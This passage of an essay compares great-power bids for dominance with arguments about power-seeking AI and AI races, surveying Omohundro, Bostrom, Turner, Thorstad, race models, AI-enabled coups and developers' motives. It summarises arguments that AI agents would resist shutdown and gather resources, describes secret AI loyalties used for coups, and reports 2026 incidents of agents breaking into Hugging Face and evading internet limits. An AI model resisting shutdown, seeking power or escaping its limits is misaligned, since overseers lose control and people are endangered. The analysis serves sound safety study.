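| Britain and the United States leaving other great powers unconquered | Water made conquest too difficult. | They were secure enough without it and had little interest in it. |

Glenn Snyder objects to the first reading of Germany's restraint because a theorist could say of any peaceful state that it was biding its time. He also suspects that Mearsheimer's choice of cases favored his theory, since Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union were among the most aggressive states Mearsheimer could have picked.

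The dates of the coalition against Germany don't fit either side's argument perfectly. The Franco-Russian alliance of 1894 came too early for the German fleet to explain it, but it also came before Germany was strong enough to make a serious bid for dominance, which by Mearsheimer's own reckoning was not until about 1903. He also concedes that his theory cannot explain why Germany stayed at peace in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in no condition to help France. A state that was maximising its power should have attacked then, but Germany let its best opportunity pass and went to war nine years later against stronger enemies.

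### Power as a means to almost any goal

In Mearsheimer's theory, states want power because they want to survive. Some artificial intelligence researchers have argued more generally that an agent wants both power and survival because they help with whatever else it wants. In an early version of this argument, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot designed only to play good chess. It could not win games while switched off, so unless its designers took precautions, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off. It could also play better with more computers, so it would have a reason to acquire them.

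In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue the same intermediate goals, including self-preservation, protecting their goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent need not be afraid or enjoy power to pursue them.

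*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, tried to prove a version of this mathematically. Its model has a finite number of states that an agent can be in, and each state gives a reward. The agent always chooses the course that brings the greatest total reward, though it may give less weight to rewards that come later. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the definition of power in state *s* as

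Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts perfectly. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns what the agent can do next. E is the average over the rewards the states might have, weighted by how likely each is. *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient agent. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

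A small example shows why the best choice tends to be the one that leaves more options. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room with three places and stay forever in whichever it likes. If being off and the three places each get a different reward at random, the highest reward will be in the room three-quarters of the time, and a sufficiently patient agent will then avoid switching off.

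The theorem generalises this. Suppose one choice leads to a set of possible futures containing a copy of everything a second choice offers, and no other choice leads to either set. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. Since switching off usually leads to only one future, the result implies that agents will avoid it under most arrangements of rewards. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

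The theorem assumes that the agent knows how its environment works and finds the best plan. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. The most important assumption for the dispute about dominance is that there is only one agent, in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Other people can appear only as part of those rules, so they don't watch the agent, form a view of its intentions and change their plans in response.

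In this setting an extra option can't hurt the agent, because the agent can ignore it. When there are rivals, even an unused option can hurt its holder. In the coalition model, a player who grew from 4.5 to 6 units of power was eliminated without having attacked anyone, because the other players changed which allies they preferred. That player would have been safer if it could have credibly given up the extra units.

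One could write rivals' reactions into the rules of Turner's model. But if seizing territory then led to a coalition and defeat, the agent would have fewer possible futures, which means less power under the theorem's definition. The result that agents tend to keep their options open could then favour restraint. Other evidence, such as the historical cases, is needed to settle whether gathering soldiers or money keeps options open.

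### From useful to worth any cost

Thorstad also objects that agents can find power useful without seizing all of it. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments for catastrophe depend on the third claim, and he thinks existing theorems at best support the first two.

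He also questions whether counting rearrangements reveals anything about a real agent. An agent acts on the rewards it has, and counting the others it might have had doesn't show how likely its designers were to produce each one. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has made a similar point about cars. Most arrangements of car parts don't work, but factories still build working cars. The comparison helps only if developers can control an AI's goals about as well as engineers control the assembly of a car, which people worried about AI doubt.

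In Thorstad's best example, designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep for ever but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. Either designers then have an easy way to keep dangerous agents occupied, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is little different from being switched off, in which case counting states does not reliably predict behaviour.

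In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) complained that such models make agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. As evidence that real systems understand more, his 2026 paper reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked it to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. This is fairly weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer to a question about ethics and still take a forbidden shortcut when it would help with a long task.

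The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has argued that power-seeking AI is a serious danger, thinks the classic argument for that danger depends heavily on takeover being easy. If an AI could take over the world by many routes with almost no risk, even a slight preference for more resources might motivate it to do so. If it might fail, it has to consider how bad failure would be and how well it could do by cooperating. A state makes the same comparison before a bid for dominance, although Carlsmith judges the results by what the AI values and not only by whether it survives. An AI could also be averse to the lying or hacking it needed to succeed, but if it had very many routes available, it could more easily find one that avoided them.

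Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a legal scholar, argues from biology and history that powerful agents with different goals mostly cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys, for instance, let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. People could probably wipe out jellyfish but find it easier to swim somewhere else. Criminal gangs and large companies often divide a market when they would lose more by fighting over it. He adds that greater ability makes it easier to avoid others or cooperate with them, as well as to destroy them, so it doesn't by itself make destruction more likely.

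His examples show that power doesn't always lead to conquest, but counting them is too reassuring. Most pairs of species never compete for anything important, so their peaceful relations reveal little about what happens when species do compete. He acknowledges that humans destroyed many rainforest species because people wanted the land, without any hostility to the species themselves. The argument is also mostly compatible with offensive realism, since Mearsheimer expects states to leave others alone when the losses from conquest would outweigh the gains. It is more persuasive as evidence that the losses from fighting often stop a holder of power short of dominance.

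### Why holders go on anyway

Even if more power endangers its holder beyond some point, many holders would still pass that point, some for sensible reasons.

States don't know how much power would make them safest. Mearsheimer treats this as a reason to gather more, but if both too much and too little can be fatal, uncertainty alone doesn't favour gathering more over holding back. Leaders probably judge by their own experience, which is misleading. A ruler who has expanded five times without disaster has five pieces of evidence that expansion is safe. By the time he gets evidence that it isn't, it may be too late to retreat.

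A holder that stops seeking more power may fall victim to one that doesn't. Imagine 100 equal states, of which ten are ambitious. Eight of the ten fail, and new moderate governments take over their land. The other two each conquer eight moderate states. Only 20% of the ambitious states survived, compared with 82% of the moderate ones, yet ambitious states now hold 18% of the land instead of 10%. Anyone who studied only the two largest states would conclude that ambition succeeds, and the remaining neighbours of those two states would have good reason to arm.

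The danger of having only moderate power has changed over time. In the eighteenth century, Poland had a weak central government and a small army, and Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it between them. Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that states between two rivals were especially likely to disappear, but that violent deaths of states became rare after 1945. She attributes much of this decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported. If that norm weakens, states will need more power to survive, even if they want nothing from their neighbours.

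The people who choose expansion often benefit early and leave the later harm to others. In the coalitions Jack Snyder describes, a shipbuilder gets paid for the fleet long before taxpayers find themselves at war. The incentives can become worse once a war is going badly. Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that the leaders of regimes like imperial Germany expected to lose power, and perhaps their freedom or their lives, even after a moderate defeat. Total defeat would not be much worse for them personally, so they had reason to fight on for a victory large enough to save them, although a compromise would have been better for the country.

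Others want something more than they want to survive. Glenn Snyder notes that France wanted Alsace-Lorraine back after 1871 largely for reasons other than its military value. *The Past and Future of War* attributes the bids for hegemony by Philip II, Louis XIV, Napoleon and both imperial and Nazi Germany to leaders' hubris. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow classified the motives behind 94 wars since 1648 and attributed 58% to standing and only 18% to security. Such classifications involve a lot of judgement, because leaders seldom have a single motive and a reputation for strength can also deter attackers.

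If Lebow is even roughly right, Mearsheimer is wrong to treat most bids for dominance as gambles to gain security. But the claim that dominance is self-defeating would also apply to fewer leaders than its supporters hope, because many leaders would be risking their survival for glory, wealth or a cause.

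## Whether a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

Napoleon and the Kaiser may have valued glory more than safety, but people who want their country to race for advanced AI usually say they want to keep the country safe. Racing fails by their own standard if it makes the country less safe.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match capable people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Those who favour racing fear that the first country to build superintelligence will have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all its rivals together. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing for AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

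### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of people who want to race to superintelligence, and argue that they make racing extremely dangerous. The first premise is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. They think this could happen only if the developer's abilities grew too suddenly for other states to keep up and the AI could defeat nuclear deterrents. The second premise is that governments are reasonably rational, put survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.

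One danger is war. A government that expects a rival's project to leave it helpless has good reason to attack before the rival finishes, for example by destroying data centres and chip factories. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited strike and hope the rival would not respond with nuclear weapons. If its spies could steal the AI instead, it would have less need to attack, but then the leader would gain very little from the race.

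Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a racing state might avoid war and find none of them promising. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might keep its project secret, but rivals could notice the enormous data centres, their electricity use and the movements of leading researchers. Or its rivals might hold off from attacking because they expected to win the race, but they would expect that only if the race were close, which would leave no time for caution.

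The developers could also lose control of the AI. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. A decisive advantage requires sudden growth in the AI's abilities, which would leave little time to test safeguards, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on much stronger ones.

The remaining danger Katzke and Futerman describe arises even if the superintelligence stays under human control. Whoever ran the project, whether a company, an official or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their own country as the country had over its rivals. A race also calls for speed and secrecy, which make it harder for legislators and the public to supervise the project.

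A state has to get past all three dangers to benefit. If, to use invented figures, it had a 60% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance of getting past each danger, its overall chance of success would be 0.6 × 0.8³, or about 31%. As with any bid for dominance, the state would have to compare these odds with its odds if it held back.

The risk of war partly trades off against the risk of losing control. Sudden progress makes an AI harder to control and leaves safety researchers less time, but it also gives rivals less warning and so less opportunity to attack. Even so, a government might attack early for fear of a sudden advance it wouldn't see coming.

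Whether the concentration of power makes racing self-defeating depends on who counts as the holder of that power. If a president used superintelligence to abolish elections, citizens who had supported the project in order to defend democracy would have defeated their own purpose. But the state would still exist, and the president might be safer. Losing control of the AI, by contrast, would endanger the citizens, the state and the president.

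### The papers of 2025 and 2026

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion but rely less on any single danger. They list five possible catastrophes: AI with the wrong goals takes over, people misuse AI that obeys them, a rival starts a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions causes a collapse, or people gradually hand over power to AI until they can't take it back. Solving the alignment problem (getting AI to act as its developers intend) would directly address only the first.

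Some people who favour racing say that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing down wouldn't help them much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that such systems are useful. But if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value if a developer feels unable to stop when an AI fails one.

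They also question whether winning would bring a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might let a country defeat rivals that have today's systems, but not rivals that are only slightly behind. Rivals could stay close by copying or stealing the leader's AI, and in 2025 no company could reliably keep out the best state hackers. This doubt makes racing less attractive, but it weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race could lead to war, because a rival that expects to catch up has less reason to attack.

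In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify the main risks as being overtaken, war and loss of control. The United States could start a race and lose it. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two countries could each believe they were stronger and go to war. Countries that fell behind might also let computers decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system that partly automated this decision.

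Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is already difficult to control, citing METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, on an incident in July 2026. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The incident shows that current AI sometimes breaks rules in pursuit of a goal, but not that a superintelligence would try to seize power, which is still disputed. The agreement between the 2025 and 2026 papers is also weaker evidence than it looks, since they share two authors and both rest mainly on argument.

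### What the two sides disagree about

A simple game shows what the dispute depends on. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first country, and the game is symmetric.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 or 5 | 1 |

If the other country holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average. If racing alone is worth 3, racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above 50%, so two countries that trust each other enough can both stay out of the race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

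Suppose racing alone is worth 5, and *p* is the chance that the other country holds back. Racing is then worth 1 + 4*p* on average, which is always more than the 4*p* from holding back. Both countries therefore race and each gets 1, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it. The countries would need an agreement that made racing less rewarding, for example by punishing whoever broke it.

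The dispute is therefore largely about whether a country would rather win alone or have nobody race. People who favour racing think a lone winner would be safe from its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think it would probably face war, an AI it could not control or tyranny at home. Even if racing alone is worth 3.9, slightly less than mutual restraint, a country should hold back only if it is at least 91% sure that the other will.

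The papers' payoffs favour restraint to different degrees. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone a value of 2, and the other two outcomes the values in the table. At those values, a country should hold back even if the other country is only 12% likely to do so. They use this to argue that inspections need not be perfect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs. They lower the value of mutual racing because of its risks, then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because a decisive advantage is doubtful. Racing is then never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other country races. Holding back becomes the better choice only after they raise mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the risks, and then only for a country that thinks the chance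 of the other holding back is above one third. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, but their case still depends heavily on cooperation working.

The game changes again if mutual racing is worse than losing. Some people would rather live under a rival's dominance than risk human extinction. If mutual racing is worth −1 and racing alone is worth 5, a country should hold back when the other is more than 50% likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but don't rely on it. A government might also be reluctant to act on it, since a rival that knew the government would yield could race without fear of a mutual race.

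A country can also influence *p*. If the United States races because it thinks China will, China may conclude it must race too. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who thinks people linked to the United States created most of the story that China is racing. But a secret Chinese programme would leave few public signs, so this evidence is only partly reassuring.

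Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which restraint fails. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. It will then build, even though this might kill everyone. Holding back would be better if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could achieve this because a superintelligence project would need very large data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware, which would make such an agreement much harder to enforce.

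### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examine how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team has a skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI, and its chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

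Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If they all choose the same *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *δ* increases its chance of winning by *δ*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *e*·*s* more to it than another team's win. But it also makes its victory less safe by *δ* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when

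*s* = *μ* / (*n*·*e*).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Two bitter enemies, with *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, choose a safety level of 0.5. Five such enemies choose 0.2. Teams take more care when skill matters more to the result. If *μ* is 2, the two enemies choose complete safety.

Solving the model for other cases gives these average chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

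| Teams | Value of another team's safe victory | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger. More information about the teams' skill can also increase it, which the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and a stronger team that expects this must take risks to stay ahead. But more information can also reduce the danger. If each team values a rival's victory half as much as its own, the danger is greatest when each team knows only its own skill, because when everyone knows who is ahead, a team with a large lead can be careful and still win.

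These results are not a good argument against inspections, because the information in the model is about skill, not whether a team is keeping an agreement. The model also leaves out war, theft and any chance to stop the race, so its percentages are poor forecasts. But it shows how careful teams could all accept a risk that each would prefer to avoid.

### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage and fears that an authoritarian government could use it to make its rule permanent. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to get well ahead of China. They could then use part of that lead to make the AI safe, and negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

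Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this argument some support, because a large lead makes the leader more careful. When everyone knows every team's skill, the strongest team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 means 40%. However, halving the enmity would reduce the danger by as much as doubling the lead, and an effort to get far ahead could easily increase the enmity. The model also treats the teams' skills as fixed, whereas a country has to race to build its lead.

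Rendall and colleagues agree that it is reasonable to fear permanent authoritarian rule, but they point out that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator in America. The plan assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and would then accept American terms. It also assumes that the American government would slow down once it was winning, but Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

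This last assumption seems the weakest. A government can always find a reason to keep its lead a little longer, especially if it doesn't know how far behind its rival is. But the critics need an answer for what happens if China races regardless of what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do then, because they think no rival is certain to race.

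Sarah Kreps offers a different argument for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage argues in the same book that speed itself is the problem, because competition encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but governments in a serious race would probably try to hide their progress.

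### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should deter one another from racing. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any government that tried to gain dominance through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and bomb data centres as a last resort. Governments that expected this would have little reason to start such a project. The risk of attack that Katzke and Futerman describe would then help keep the peace.

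Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might gain time but doubt that it would last. As algorithms improve, developers will need fewer chips and could spread them over many sites, so destroying the largest data centres would no longer stop them. Better security might also defeat saboteurs and hackers, leaving missiles as the only threat. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in recent wars.

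A mistake could also start a war. For deterrence to work, each government has to know roughly what would provoke an attack. AI progress is harder to detect than a nuclear test, because a project can cross a dangerous threshold without any visible change to the building. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was about to succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are therefore unsure whether governments should adopt this strategy, though they note that an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war.

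A more pessimistic article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that fear of destruction won't stop a race if governments think losing their sovereignty would be worse. Governments have sometimes talked as if they believed this, but the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly for more than forty years, even when each feared that the other wanted to dominate the world.

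### Would a rival attack?

Both *The Manhattan Trap* and the sabotage proposal depend on governments taking preventive attack seriously. Rendall and colleagues doubt they would, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

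Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues distinguishes wanting to attack from deciding to attack. Before deciding to attack, a frightened government must also believe that the attack would work and that the consequences would be tolerable. Its rival can discourage an attack by protecting or dispersing data centres, threatening to retaliate, or offering to share information and technology. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work and then copy them.

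History mostly supports the doubters. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as did the Soviet Union in 1969, but neither went ahead. However, none of these governments expected to lose its independence as soon as the rival's programme succeeded, whereas a government that fully believed Katzke and Futerman's first premise would.

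### How decisive the advantage would be

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes that premise in Kreps and colleagues' collection. Before nuclear weapons, a country as small and poor as North Korea could not have defended itself against a determined great power without an ally. Today the United States has about fourteen times North Korea's population and thousands more nuclear warheads, but cannot safely invade it. Fearon thinks a country with superintelligence, however rich and inventive it became, still could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power.

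To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, an attacker with superintelligence would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. If there were only 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move its launchers at random. If the attacker's missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country instead.

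Early nuclear history also gives reason to doubt that a lead in a powerful technology immediately gives a country control over others. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it didn't stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or building a bomb of its own. The United States had few bombs at first and little appetite for another war.

Fearon's argument weakens the case of both sides in the dispute. If a lead in AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence, China has less reason to attack an American project, and the United States has less reason to race out of fear that China will dominate it. He makes an exception for AI that could take control of people's minds, though he thinks this unlikely. He adds that if AI did give its owners godlike powers, no system of accountability would make it safe to trust even one's own government with them.

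His argument gives no reason to think that countries without nuclear weapons or a protector would be safe. It also doesn't address loss of control, on which he says he has no considered view. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can say what it would be able to do. A danger that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily unlikely. Still, his case shows that a decisive advantage would require much more than being the first to build a very capable AI. The more sudden and complete the advantage has to be, the less likely any country is to get it.

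### Whether AI would remove the older limits

In the past, a state that grew too strong usually gave its rivals years to respond. Suppose a state starts out equal to each of four rivals, and its power doubles every ten years while theirs doubles every twenty. It needs forty years to match all four combined. If its power doubles every three months and theirs every six, it needs only one year. Governments often take longer than that to form an alliance, let alone build the weapons for a war.

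Superintelligence might therefore make a state too powerful for a coalition to stop, like the player in the coalition model who grows too fast for the others to respond. However, better weapons take longer to make than to design. Fearon points out that a military still needs factories, training and thousands of practical decisions before it can use a new idea. Rivals could use this delay to copy the technology, pool their resources or attack. AI could shorten the delay by running the factories as well, but building the first automated factories would still take time.

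The limits on rulers' power at home are also at risk. Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them, run their governments and pay taxes. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could end this dependence. Once machines do most of the work, governments and companies will earn little from people's labour and have less reason to educate them, keep them healthy or listen to them. Drago and Laine compare this with states that live on oil revenue.

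The comparison with oil is useful but inconclusive, because the evidence that oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, but AI could replace them too, so its effect might be much stronger than oil's. If Drago and Laine are right, most citizens would lose influence, while a ruler who kept control of the AI would be more secure.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use such AI to seize power. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally. The head of an AI company could give its systems secret loyalties that would remain after the government adopted those systems. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup. None of them would need to persuade thousands of soldiers to take part.

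Soldiers have stopped coups before. When Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, commanders of elite units were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines trained to obey one person would carry out such an order. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders and let outside experts check it for hidden loyalties. A government rushing to beat a foreign rival might skip these precautions, which is one reason a race could make a domestic coup easier.

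A ruler who replaced his generals with AI would have fewer people to fear, but he would still depend on the engineers who trained and maintained it. He could not easily tell whether they had given it a secret loyalty to someone else, and he would also have to trust the AI itself. Xenophon's Hiero had the same trouble with his guards, but they were human, and he could hire others to watch them. A ruler who made sure the AI was loyal to him could be safer from threats at home than Stalin was, and his subjects would find it much harder to remove him.

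## What moves AI developers, and which motives the argument reaches

The dangers of racing give AI developers a reason to stop only if racing threatens something they want. Commentators attribute at least five motives to them: keeping their company alive, stopping someone worse from dominating first, working on safety from the front of the field, profit and prestige, and personal control. Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, who were trying to persuade investors, recruits or judges. Their private emails are somewhat better evidence than their public essays, but OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails to defend itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders.

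### The founders' emails

OpenAI's founders feared a rival before the company existed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message from May 2015 in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The founders announced OpenAI as a non-profit that December.

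The same fear soon became a reason to raise more money. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this was perhaps "another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and, at some unknown date, a government project.

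Musk also advised his colleagues that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be prudent for one company, but if all companies do it, they create a security dilemma. The founders overestimated how fast the technology would move, too. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years.

That autumn the founders argued over who would control the new company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted more than half of the shares and wanted to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly and he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a larger board. Sutskever and Brockman replied that his terms gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, whatever he currently intended. They reminded him that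 he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same email from the court case, so OpenAI is not the only source for it.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his reasons had changed, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions. People who had founded a company partly to stop someone else from dominating AI now suspected one another of wanting control or money.

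In January 2018 Musk warned that without dramatic action, everyone except Google would "be consigned to irrelevance". Brockman answered that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email he called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. He may well have meant both, but describing the moral high ground as a tool makes his concern for safety harder to separate from his plans for the company.

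OpenAI's Charter, published that April, turned some of these worries into promises. The company promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A company that mainly feared a reckless winner would make this promise, because it wouldn't mind a careful rival winning. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and it has not announced that any of them do. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society, which gave it a reason to keep racing.

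### What the companies say now

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if Anthropic didn't build advanced AI, people might lose its benefits or authoritarian governments might get it first, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He says the whole industry should slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

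In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how a company at the front could make AI safer. He says other companies can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Those companies, he says, almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

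Companies talk more about survival when they discuss money. In a 2023 document obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but building too slowly was the greater risk. Anthropic's prediction has not held up well. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei now says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

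Zuckerberg also appeals to fear of other countries. In an August 2026 essay, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he stresses the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". As for profit, Quartz reports that Amodei has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a trap, but it notes that his essay also reads as a way of positioning his own company.

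Other leaders responded quickly to Amodei's September essay. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman agreed the industry should pace itself and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but leave each company with better AI than anyone outside it could use. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

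### What they gave up in 2026

A company's claim to put safety first is more convincing when the company gives up something it would have kept if it cared only about profit. OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of the following changes themselves, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Month in 2026 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards |
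| August | OpenAI | Paused part of its training for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold |
| August | Anthropic | Paused its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access |
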